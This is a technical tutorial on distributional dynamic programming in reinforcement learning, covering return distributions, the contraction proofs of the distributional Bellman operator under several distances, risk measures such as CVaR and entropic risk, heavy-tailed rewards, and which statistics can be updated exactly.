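# Distributional dynamic programming: computing whole return distributions with Bellman updates

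## Returns, values and ordinary dynamic programming

Dynamic programming works out the long-run consequences of decisions one step at a time. Ordinary dynamic programming gives each situation a decision-maker can be in a single number, the average total reward that will follow. Distributional dynamic programming replaces that number with the whole probability distribution of the total. The distribution shows a one-in-ten chance of disaster explicitly, while the average would only be somewhat lower because of it. Researchers use the method mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a book-length treatment of the theory.

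### Decisions, rewards and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a numerical reward at every step, which may be random. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The decision-maker, or agent, picks actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the states form a random chain.

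The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps an endless sum finite, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. We can also read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The total reward of a process that stops at random in this way has the same mean as the discounted return, but a different spread.

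Munos (2019) explains that the return is random because the rewards, the transitions and possibly the policy are random, and gives a small example. A fair coin is tossed at every step, the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and γ = ½. The return can be anywhere from 0 (all tails) to 2 (all heads).

### Bellman equations and how to solve them

Split off the first reward and the return has a simple structure, G = R₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state. Taking averages on both sides gives an equation for the value V_π(s), the mean return from state s under policy π:

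V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V_π(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the average immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The equation above is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, named after Richard Bellman. In the coin example it becomes V = ½ + ½V, so V = 1. With finitely many states, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, one per state, which a computer can solve directly. Computing the value of a fixed policy, by any method, is called policy evaluation.

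Finding a good policy is control, and the corresponding equation has a maximum over actions where the other has an average:

V⋆(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ]

Its solution V⋆ gives the best mean return that any policy can achieve from each state. An agent that knows V⋆ can act optimally if, in every state, it takes an action that attains the maximum. Such an action is called greedy with respect to V⋆.

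The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, so matrix algebra can no longer solve it. Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess V₀, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. In Murphy's grid world, three cells stand in a row, entering the goal beyond the last one gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. From a guess of zero everywhere, the reward's effect spreads back one cell per sweep. The values are (0, 0, 1) after the first sweep, (0, 0.9, 1) after the second and (0.81, 0.9, 1) after the third, and then they stop changing.

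In general the process does not stop so neatly, but it still converges because the update is a contraction. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at any state. Averaging over next states cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. Taking the maximum does not increase it either, because if every entry of one list is within γd of the matching entry of another, their largest entries are also within γd of each other. One update therefore reduces the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was.

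A contraction has exactly one fixed point, that is, one input which it returns unchanged. There cannot be two. If they were a distance d apart, an update would leave both where they are and yet put them at most γd apart, which is possible only if d = 0. And repeated updates do arrive at one: if the first update moves the guess by c, the next moves it by at most γc, the one after by at most γ²c, and the steps still to come after n updates add up to no more than γⁿc/(1−γ). So the guesses settle down, and an update leaves their limit alone. (The space of guesses must have no holes where the limit ought to be. Mathematicians call such a space complete.)

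Stefan Banach proved this principle in 1922 for any objects between which one can define a distance, so it applies to distributions as well as numbers. It requires the map to multiply every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. The map x ↦ x + 1/x, on the numbers from 1 upwards, brings every pair of points closer together but has no such factor, and it has no fixed point because it always increases x.

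How fast the guesses converge depends on γ. To cut the error by a factor of 100, value iteration needs at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. It can also stop before it converges, with a bounded loss. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) restate the classical result that the greedy policy after n sweeps falls short of the optimum by at most 2γⁿ/(1−γ) times the largest error of the first guess.

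Policy iteration also finds the optimal values. It evaluates the current policy completely, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to the resulting values, and repeats. The new policy is never worse than the old one, and Murphy gives the argument in matrix form. Following the new policy for one step and the old one thereafter is at least as good as following the old one throughout, because the new policy chooses the best first step. The same reasoning extends to two steps of the new policy, then three, and in the limit to following it forever. With finite sets of states and actions there are only finitely many deterministic policies (eight, for three states and two actions), so the policy can improve only finitely many times. When it stops improving, its values satisfy the equation with the maximum, whose only solution is the optimal values.

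### Two gambles with the same mean

Ordinary dynamic programming works only with mean returns. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each of which ends the process. One returns 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the other returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean return of 5, so they tie for the maximum in the Bellman equation. An agent that stores only means has no basis for preferring either, although most people would want to know about the possible −40 before choosing.

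The cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the return is x or less, fully describes such a gamble. For the risky action, F is 0 below −40, 0.1 from −40 up to 10, and 1 from 10 onwards. Quantiles give the same information in the other direction, from probabilities to returns. The quantile at level τ is the smallest x for which F(x) reaches τ, so the risky action has a 0.05-quantile of −40 and a 0.2-quantile of 10. Its median, the 0.5-quantile, is also 10, against 4 for the steady action. Ranking the two actions by median therefore favours the risky one, so using a statistic other than the mean does not by itself make a choice cautious.

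Expected utility is the mean of a function f of the return. If f(x) = x, this is the ordinary mean. If f is 1 for positive returns and 0 otherwise, the expected utility is the probability of a positive return, which is 1 for the steady action and 0.9 for the risky one. For a cautious chooser, f rises less and less steeply, so losses weigh more than gains of the same size. For example, if f counts each unit lost in full and each unit gained at half, the steady action scores 2.5 and the risky one scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5, so the two actions no longer tie.

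The exponential utility, f(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β, has a special place in this subject, because it fits step-by-step computation unusually well. People often convert its mean back into units of reward:

ρ(G) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

where E stands for the mean. The result is the entropic risk measure, the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. The logarithm and the factor in front only rescale, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out, so for a given β the ranking of gambles is the same with or without them. With β = 0.1 the steady action is worth 4.95 and the risky one about −17.6. With β = 0.01 the risky one is worth 3.71, and as β goes to 0 its worth approaches the mean of 5. For any positive β a gamble is worth no more than its mean paid for sure, a property that *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning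 under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) identifies with risk aversion; for negative β the inequality turns round and the chooser seeks risk. Sign conventions vary. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write λ for −β, so for them caution means a negative parameter.

The entropic measure does not scale in proportion to the gamble, which will matter once rewards are discounted. Doubling both outcomes of the risky action lowers its worth at β = 0.1 from −17.6 to about −57, whereas proportional scaling would give −35.2. Proportional scaling is one of the standard requirements for what finance theorists call a coherent risk measure, so the entropic measure is not coherent. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) contrasts it in this respect with CVaR, which is coherent.

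Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction τ of returns, or equivalently the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to τ. The finance paper *Expected Shortfall* motivates it by comparing the smallest loss among the worst few per cent of cases with the expected loss among them. A quantile gives only the smallest loss, which can be the same for two portfolios even when one has a far worse tail.

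For the risky action at τ = 0.2, the worst fifth of the probability consists of the 0.1 at −40 and another 0.1 from the lump at 10, so CVaR is (−4 + 1)/0.2 = −15. For the steady action it is 4. Averaging every outcome at or below the risky action's 0.2-quantile, which is 10, would instead include its whole distribution and give the mean, 5. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the competing definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ where a distribution has jumps. The approximate return distributions that computers store often consist entirely of jumps, so the definition by averaged quantiles is the better one to use.

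### Randomness of outcomes and ignorance of the model

A return distribution describes the randomness that remains when the model is known, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Its spread is easy to mistake for epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the model. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss. With an unfamiliar coin, the probability of heads is also unknown. Tossing that coin a thousand times would nearly remove the uncertainty about the probability, but it would not make the next toss predictable.

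*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) also assigns a distribution to every state, but it is a distribution over values, and its spread comes from not knowing the transition probabilities. To sample from it, one picks a model that is plausible given the data and computes the mean return under that model. Taking the mean averages out the randomness of outcomes, so only uncertainty about the mean remains, and this vanishes as data accumulate. More data also reduces the errors in an estimated return distribution, but the estimate converges to a distribution that keeps the spread caused by randomness in the environment.

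Confusing uncertainty about an action's average reward with the spread of its returns can lead to bad choices, as *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves with an agent that explores by Thompson sampling. In each round, the agent draws one sample from its beliefs about each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and the other always gives 0.9. If the agent knows this, it has no uncertainty about the averages and should take the 0.9 every time. If it samples from the return distributions instead, it draws a 1 for the first action in half of the rounds and chooses that action, although its average reward is 0.4 lower. The agent then loses an average of 0.2 per round forever, because it has nothing left to learn. The opposite mistake, treating certainty about the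 odds as an absence of risk, is just as bad for a cautious agent, which may know the risky action's odds exactly and still face a one in ten chance of −40.

### When each state stores a distribution

In ordinary dynamic programming, the update multiplies the value of each next state by γ, adds the reward and averages the results. The distributional update applies similar steps to whole distributions. Discounting shrinks each next state's distribution towards zero and the reward shifts it, as *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates. The update then mixes these distributions in proportion to the probabilities of the next states, instead of averaging their means. Every quantity defined above, from the median to CVaR, can be computed from the resulting distribution.

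Return distributions are harder to work with than single numbers. There are many ways to measure the distance between two distributions, and whether the update is a contraction depends on which one is chosen. The maximum in the control equation also needs a criterion for ranking distributions, because whether the steady or the risky action is better depends on what someone cares about. Distributions can also take much more memory to store. In Munos's coin example, the value is 1, while the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the first thirty tosses alone can produce more than a billion different totals.

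## Proofs for a fixed policy: why return distributions converge

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, and write G(s) for its random return from state s. With R for the first reward and S′ for the random next state, splitting off the first reward as before gives

G(s) =ᵈ R + γG(S′)  for every state s.

This is the distributional Bellman equation. The sign =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not take the same value. R and S′ may depend on each other, since the reward often depends on the next state, but given S′, the return that follows is independent of R.

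The sign =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same distribution, and reading it as plain equality gives wrong answers. In the coin example, with a single state, a reward of 0 or 1 with even chance and γ = ½, the equation is G =ᵈ R + ½G. The G on the right is the return from the second toss onwards. It has the same distribution as the G on the left and is independent of the first toss. Treating the two G's as one number would give G = 2R, so the return would be 0 or 2, each half the time. That has the correct mean of 1, but its variance is 1 instead of ⅓, and it wrongly excludes returns such as 0.7.

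### One update, taken apart

A guess η assigns a distribution η(s) to each state s. The distributional Bellman operator maps η to a new guess, whose distribution at s is the distribution of R + γX, where X is drawn from η(S′). Although R, S′ and X are random, the operator is deterministic, so anyone who knows the model can compute the update without drawing samples.

The textbook by Bellemare and colleagues builds the update out of scaling, shifting and mixing. Suppose an action earns a reward of 2, γ is ½, and the agent then faces one of two gambles with equal probability, the steady one (4 or 6, with equal probability) or the risky one (10 with probability 0.9, −40 with probability 0.1). Scaling by γ turns the steady gamble into 2 or 3 and the risky one into 5 or −20. Shifting by the reward gives 4 or 5 for the steady gamble and 7 or −18 for the risky one. Mixing over the two next states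 gives probability 0.25 to 4, 0.25 to 5, 0.45 to 7 and 0.05 to −18. The mean of this distribution is 4.5, which matches the ordinary Bellman update, 2 + ½ × 5.

Mixing averages the probabilities without changing the outcomes. The agent lands in one state or the other, so an outcome of −18 is still possible, with half its former probability. If the agent instead held half of each gamble, it would receive the average of their outcomes, and its worst case would be milder.

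The same update has a compact form in cumulative distribution functions. R + γX is at most x exactly when X is at most (x − R)/γ, so

F_new,s(x) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) F_s′((x − r)/γ)

where p(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy and r is the reward for that move. If the reward is random, we average over it too.

### Where the idea came from

Interest in the whole return is almost as old as Bellman's equation. The early work belongs to operations research: Jaquette in 1973 looked beyond the mean of the return, and Sobel in 1982 gave a formula for its variance. Write V(s) for the mean return from s and σ²(s) for its variance. Then

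σ²(s) = Var[R + γV(S′)] + γ² E[σ²(S′)]

which is itself a Bellman equation, with γ² as the discount factor. In the coin example it becomes σ² = ¼ + ¼σ², which gives the ⅓ above.

Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the distributional update is not a contraction in total variation distance, a common way to compare distributions. Proving contraction required a different distance, and Rösler's 1992 study of fixed points among distributions provided the tools. Morimura and colleagues brought return distributions into reinforcement learning in 2010, mainly to build risk-sensitive agents. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos extended Rösler's argument to Markov decision processes and argued that the return distribution was worth studying for its own sake. The 2023 textbook collects the theory that followed.

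### The contraction proof

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a heap of probability and measures how far the probability must travel to form another heap. To define it we need couplings. A coupling of two distributions is any way to draw a pair (X, Y) such that X alone has the first distribution and Y alone has the second. The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p ≥ 1, is the least value of

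(E|X − Y|ᵖ)^(1/p)

over all couplings. On the real line the best coupling matches quantiles, the lowest outcomes with the lowest and the highest with the highest. For the steady and risky gambles at order 1, it pairs the −40 with a tenth of the probability at 4, and the 10 with everything else. The average distance is 0.1 × 44 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.8, although the two means are equal.

A guess has one distribution per state, so we compare two guesses η and η′ by d, the largest Wasserstein distance between their distributions at any state. We claim that updating both guesses once reduces this distance to at most γd.

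For every state s′, choose the best coupling (X_s′, Y_s′) of η(s′) and η′(s′). Now fix a state s and update both guesses with shared luck: draw the action, the reward R and the next state S′ once, and use them for both. Then R + γX_S′ has exactly the distribution that the update of η assigns to s, and R + γY_S′ has the one that comes from η′. So this is a legitimate coupling of the two new distributions. The reward cancels in the difference, which leaves

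E|γX_S′ − γY_S′|ᵖ = γᵖ Σ_s′ p(s′|s) E|X_s′ − Y_s′|ᵖ ≤ γᵖdᵖ.

Taking the p-th root shows that the L^p distance between the returns under this coupling is at most γd. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such distance over all couplings, so it is also at most γd. Since s was arbitrary, the bound holds for every s, which completes the proof.

Only the scaling shrinks the distance between the two guesses. The shift leaves that distance unchanged because it adds the same reward to both, and mixing doesn't increase it because both runs move to the same next state.

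To apply Banach's theorem, we also need a complete space that the update never leaves. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022) give the conditions in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*. The distributions with a finite p-th moment (E|X|ᵖ < ∞) form a complete space under the order-p distance. If every reward has a finite p-th moment, an update keeps the guess inside that space. The update therefore has exactly one fixed point in the space, and after n updates the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. The true return distributions satisfy the equation, so they are that fixed point.

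When return distributions converge in Wasserstein distance, their means converge at least as fast, because two means can't differ by more than the order-1 distance. If all moments of the rewards are finite, all moments of the return converge too. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* credits Sobel with the result that the operator is a contraction in variance, but this holds only between guesses that have the same means. For example, if two next states are equally likely and the reward is fixed, one guess might assign a certain return of 0 to the first state and 1 to the second, while another assigns a certain return of 0 to both. Every variance is zero in both guesses, but after one update the first guess has variance γ²/4 and the second still has none. The variances do eventually converge, once the means have settled.

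### The coin example, update by update

We can check directly that the return in the coin example is uniform on [0, 2]. Halving a return with this distribution gives the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Adding a reward of 1 shifts that to [1, 2], adding a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged, and an even mixture of the two is uniform on [0, 2] again.

If we start from the guess that the return is always 0, one update gives two possible returns, 0 and 1. The second update gives 0, ½, 1 and 1½, and the third gives eight values from 0 to 1¾. After n updates there are 2ⁿ equally likely atoms (single points that carry probability), spaced 2^(1−n) apart.

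The nth guess is the distribution of the return from the first n tosses alone. The full return adds 2⁻ⁿ times a fresh return whose mean is 1, so coupling the two through the same tosses moves probability an average distance of 2⁻ⁿ. No coupling can do better, because the means are 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 1, and the order-1 Wasserstein distance is never less than the gap between the means. The distance is therefore exactly 2⁻ⁿ. It halves at every update, which is the slowest rate the theorem permits at γ = ½, so no factor smaller than γ can hold for all problems.

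Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For every n, the event that the return is one of the 2ⁿ atoms has probability 1 under the guess and 0 under the uniform distribution, so the distance is always 1. It is 1 even after ten updates, when the 1,024 atoms lie within a thousandth of the true distribution on average.

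### Why some distances fail

Shrinking the outcomes of two distributions by the same factor changes the outcomes' values but not their probabilities. Total variation distance compares only the probabilities of events, so it stays the same. So does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and is infinite if an event is possible under the first distribution but impossible under the second. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Shrinking the outcomes squeezes both curves horizontally, which leaves that gap unchanged.

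Scaling returns by γ does not shrink these measures, so they may never decrease. For example, if a single state pays a reward of 0 at every step, the true return is 0. Updates that start from a guess of 1 produce γ, then γ², and so on, so the Wasserstein distance to the true return shrinks by a factor of γ each time. The total variation distance stays at 1 and the divergence stays infinite. The Kolmogorov distance also stays at 1, because the guess never puts any probability at or below 0, where all of the true probability lies.

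Return distributions can converge in a given distance even when the Bellman update is not a contraction in that distance. In the coin example, the Kolmogorov distance falls to 2⁻ⁿ because the true distribution is smooth. If a return has a density that never exceeds C, a vertical gap of height h between its cumulative distribution function and another takes a width of at least h/C to close, so the area between the two curves is at least h²/(2C). On the real line, that area equals the order-1 Wasserstein distance, so a small Wasserstein distance implies a small Kolmogorov distance. In *On Policy Evaluation Algorithms in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2024) prove error bounds for their approximate algorithms in both distances, and also for densities where these exist.

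### The Cramér distance

The Cramér distance also measures the gap between two cumulative distribution functions, but it squares the gap, integrates over all x and takes the square root. Let H_s be the difference between two guesses' functions at state s. By the formula for the update, the new difference at s is an average of the old ones, each shifted and squeezed:

H_new,s(x) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) H_s′((x − r)/γ).

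The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and shrinking a curve horizontally by a factor of γ multiplies the area under its square by γ. A Bellman update therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most γ, and the distance by at most √γ.

At γ = 0.99 the Cramér contraction factor √γ is about 0.995, so the Cramér bound needs twice as many updates as the Wasserstein bound for the same relative reduction. Most of this difference comes from the units of the two distances. Two certain returns that differ by L have Wasserstein distance L and Cramér distance √L, so multiplying the gap by γ multiplies the Cramér distance by only √γ. Convergence can also be faster than the bound. In the coin example, the Cramér distance halves at every update, while the theorem guarantees only a factor of about 0.71.

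If we integrate the p-th power of the gap and take the p-th root, the same argument gives a factor of γ^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the Wasserstein distance again, and p = 2 gives the Cramér distance. As p grows, the distance approaches the Kolmogorov distance and the factor approaches 1.

| Distance | Guaranteed factor per update | Coin example after n updates |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | γ | 2⁻ⁿ |
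| Cramér | √γ | about 0.82 × 2⁻ⁿ |
| Kolmogorov | none below 1 | 2⁻ⁿ |
| Total variation | none below 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | none below 1 | infinite |

The choice of distance matters in practice because learning programs often fit their distributions by reducing a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easy to compute but does not guarantee a contraction. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Distributional Soft Bellman Operator under the Cramér Geometry* about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Some programs of this kind have been unstable on hard control tasks. The missing guarantee is one of several possible causes, and the paper does not test it. They prove that the update with the bonus contracts by a factor of √γ in the Cramér distance, provided the average size of the reward and bonus combined stays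 bounded across states and actions. The bonus only changes how far the update shifts each distribution, which does not affect the contraction.

The difference formula has another use. The update is linear in H: double the difference between two guesses and the difference after the update doubles too. Linear maps are open to spectral analysis, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies and studies what the map does to each. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric*, set this up with characteristic functions, φ(ω) = E[e^(iωX)], which encode a distribution by frequency ω. In these terms the squared Cramér distance is

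(1/2π) ∫ |φ₁(ω) − φ₂(ω)|² / ω² dω.

The weight 1/ω² goes to infinity as the frequency ω approaches 0, so the update is not a well-behaved linear operator on the space of waves. The paper replaces the weight with 1/(ω² + ε), for a small positive ε, and proves that the resulting distance increases to the Cramér distance as ε goes to 0.

With the new weight, the integral for two sure outcomes L apart is (1 − e^(−L√ε))/√ε. This tends to L as ε goes to 0, as it should, but for any fixed ε it levels off once L is large. Moving two very distant outcomes closer by a factor γ then barely changes the integral, so no contraction factor below 1 holds for all pairs. The convergence guarantee still has to come from the Cramér distance. So far the spectral form provides a foundation for later analysis but no proof of faster convergence.

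For a fixed policy, the coupling proof of contraction in Wasserstein distance requires only finite p-th moments, which bounded rewards guarantee. Wang and colleagues also remark that this contraction requires restrictive assumptions and fails in general, which is too pessimistic here. The Cramér distance applies somewhat more widely, since it stays finite for some distributions that have no mean.

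### A test for a whole family of distances

Wasserstein distances can be awkward to estimate from samples, and many programs use a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how alike two outcomes are. The squared discrepancy between two distributions is

E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

where X and X′ are independent draws from the first distribution and Y and Y′ from the second. With k(x, y) = −|x − y|, this equals twice the squared Cramér distance.

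For which kernels does the update contract? Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Bellman Contraction under MMD*, give an exact answer. For a factor τ below 1 and every possible reward q, form the new kernel

τk(x, y) − k(q + γx, q + γy).

The squared discrepancy falls by the factor τ in every decision process with discount γ if and only if this kernel is conditionally positive definite for every q. A kernel k is conditionally positive definite if Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for all points xᵢ and all weights wᵢ that sum to zero. The weights sum to zero because they represent a difference between two distributions, each with total probability 1.

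For the kernels −|x − y|^α, with α between 0 and 2, the squared discrepancy contracts by a factor of γ^α, so a larger α gives faster contraction. Contraction is fastest at α = 2, but there the squared discrepancy reduces to twice the squared difference of the means and ignores every other difference between the distributions. Debes and Tuytelaars find more generally that kernels with faster contraction tend to distinguish distributions less well.

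They also prove that kernels which level off at large distances, such as the popular Gaussian kernel, fail the test. To explain why programs that use the Gaussian kernel nevertheless perform well, they argue that rewards of size at most r_max keep every return within r_max/(1 − γ) of zero, so the kernel only has to pass the test on that range. Their numerical checks support this, but checking finitely many points can only refute contraction, not prove it over the whole range.

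For returns with several components, such as speed and energy use, *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, a kernel-based distance identifies the same return distribution as the Wasserstein contraction does.

### Unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards

Wasserstein distances can be infinite when rewards are heavy-tailed, that is, when extreme values are not rare enough for the moments to exist. Insurance and finance supply such rewards. Gerstenberg and colleagues settle when a solution exists without assuming any moments, for finitely many states and actions. Four statements turn out to be equivalent:

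- The distributional Bellman equation has a solution.
- The sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … converges with probability 1 from every starting state.
- E[log⁺|R|] is finite at every essential state, where log⁺ is the logarithm for numbers above 1 and zero otherwise.
- Repeated updates converge from any initial guess.

When these conditions hold, the solution is unique among all distributions, whereas the Wasserstein proof gives uniqueness only among those with finite p-th moments. An essential state is one to which the process can always return. The process visits other states only finitely often, so their rewards cannot prevent the sum from converging, however extreme they are.

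The condition involves a logarithm because discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the sum can diverge only if rewards as large as γ⁻ᵗ keep occurring. The expected number of such rewards is the sum over t of the probability that |R| exceeds γ⁻ᵗ, or equivalently that log|R| exceeds t log(1/γ). That sum is finite exactly when log⁺|R| has a finite mean. Very few distributions violate this condition, but one that does has P(R > x) = 1/ln x for x above e. With γ = ½, the reward at step t exceeds 2ᵗ with probability 1/(t ln 2) for t ≥ 2, and these probabilities add up to infinity. Infinitely many terms of the discounted sum are then larger than 1, so the return does not exist.

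Uniqueness follows from writing out n updates at once. Starting from any guess η, the result at state s is the distribution of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿX

with X drawn from the guess at the state reached after n steps. The last term fades whatever the guess was, so every starting point leads to the same limit. The convergence here is weak convergence: the cumulative distribution function approaches the true one at every point where the true one has no jump.

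The distributional Bellman equation can have a solution even when the mean reward does not exist. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If a single state gives independent standard Cauchy rewards, the ordinary Bellman equation is meaningless because it uses the average reward. The distributional equation still has exactly one solution, a Cauchy distribution wider than the reward distribution by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and its median and other quantiles are all well defined.

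Several properties of the rewards carry over to the returns. Gerstenberg and colleagues collect the standard cases. Rewards of size at most K give returns of size at most K/(1 − γ), and rewards with finite p-th moments give returns with finite p-th moments. Their newer result concerns power-law tails. Suppose there is a single state, which gives rewards for which P(R > x) is close to c/x^α for large x. Then the return has the same kind of tail, with c/(1 − γ^α) in place of c, because a very large return almost always comes from one very large reward. If that reward arrives at step t, counting from 0, it has to exceed x/γᵗ, which happens with probability about cγ^(αt)/x^α, and summing over t gives the result. With α = 2 and γ = 0.9, extreme returns are about 5.3 times as likely as extreme rewards of the same size. When there are several states, each state's tail counts in proportion to how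 often the process visits it, with visits discounted by γ^α per step. They suggest that a program could build the tail in from the start instead of approximating it with finitely many atoms.

### Many states, and states the agent cannot see

These contraction results all use the largest distance over states. In a large problem, a program gets data from only some states, and no amount of that data can bound the error at the others. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) instead averages the distance over the states and actions the policy visits, discounting later visits. It reproduces a 2023 proof by Wu and colleagues that the update still contracts in this averaged Wasserstein distance, by a factor of γ^(1−1/(2p)), which is √γ for order p = 1. The factor is larger than γ because a state can have up to 1/γ times as much weight one step ahead as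 it has in the average, so an update can put more weight on the states where the guess is worst.

When an agent has only noisy readings of the state, it can keep a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. The belief contains everything relevant in the agent's history, so it can serve as the state. Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2025) use this in *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* to show that, for bounded rewards, the update on beliefs contracts by a factor of γ in the largest Wasserstein distance, for every finite order p.

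The return distribution of a belief reflects the agent's uncertainty about the state. Suppose the agent is 90% sure it is in a state where its plan returns exactly 10, and otherwise the plan returns exactly −40. Neither state involves any risk, but the belief has the same return distribution as a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1.

Beliefs form a continuum, so there are infinitely many states, and the equation alone no longer has a unique solution. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., the agent always moves from n to n + 1, and every reward is 0. The true return is 0 everywhere, but the guess that state n returns exactly γ⁻ⁿ also satisfies the equation, because γ × γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = γ⁻ⁿ. The contraction proof does not exclude this guess, since its largest distance from the true return is infinite. If rewards are bounded, the true returns lie in a fixed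 interval, and the true return distributions are the only solution that stays within a fixed interval.

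## Storing a return distribution in finite memory

The convergence proofs assume exact updates, but exact distributions can soon outgrow a computer's memory. In the coin example, the guess after n updates has 2ⁿ atoms. Or suppose each state leads to three next states with two possible rewards each, and each state's distribution starts with 51 atoms. One update can then produce 306 atoms, and a second 1,836. Growth is slower when atoms coincide. For example, without discounting, the total of n coin tosses takes only n + 1 values. Discounting usually prevents this because it gives each toss a different weight.

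A program can keep memory finite by storing a few statistics of each distribution, such as its mean and variance, if it can update them without knowing the rest of the distribution. Otherwise, it has to replace each updated distribution with a nearby one that fits a fixed format, which introduces some error.

### Statistics that a program can update exactly

Sobel's variance formula follows from a standard fact about variance: the variance of a random quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. Once we know the first reward R and the next state S′, the return has mean R + γV(S′) and variance γ²σ²(S′). Therefore

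σ²(s) = Var[R + γV(S′)] + γ² E[σ²(S′)].

For the coin this is the earlier equation σ² = ¼ + ¼σ², with solution ⅓.

The formula uses the means as well as the variances, so a program can update both if it stores both for every state, but not if it stores only the variances.

Higher moments work in the same way. Write M_j(s) for the mean of G(s)ʲ. Expanding (R + γG′)ᵏ with the binomial theorem gives

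M_k(s) = Σₘ (k choose m) γᵏ⁻ᵐ E[Rᵐ M_{k−m}(S′)],

where m runs from 0 to k. The right-hand side uses no moment above the k-th. For the coin, the first moment is 1 and the second is 4/3, and the formula for the third becomes M₃ = 7/4 + M₃/8. The solution is M₃ = 2, as it should be for a uniform return on [0, 2].

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "Bellman closed" in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if, in every decision process, the same formula gives their values at a state from the reward, the discount factor and their values at the next states. The set of the first k moments is Bellman closed for every k.

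They also prove that hardly anything else is. Among finite sets of expected utilities, the only Bellman-closed ones carry exactly the same information as the first L moments, for some L. To see why, suppose a program stores the means of the functions h₁, …, h_K. To update the mean of h_k, it has to work out E[h_k(r + γX)] from the stored means of X, for any reward r. When we mix two distributions, all of these means mix in the same proportions, so the formula can only be a weighted sum of the stored means plus a constant. Applying it to a return that is certain to be x gives

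h_k(r + γx) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + … + a_K h_K(x),

where the coefficients may depend on r and γ but not on x. So however far we shift h_k, the result must be a combination of the same few functions. By a theorem that Engert proved in 1970, only sums of terms of the form xˡe^(λx), powers times exponentials, behave in this way. Discounting then eliminates the exponentials. One update turns e^(λx) into e^(λγx), the next turns that into e^(λγ²x), and no finite set contains the whole sequence. Polynomials survive, because rescaling x does not change their degree.

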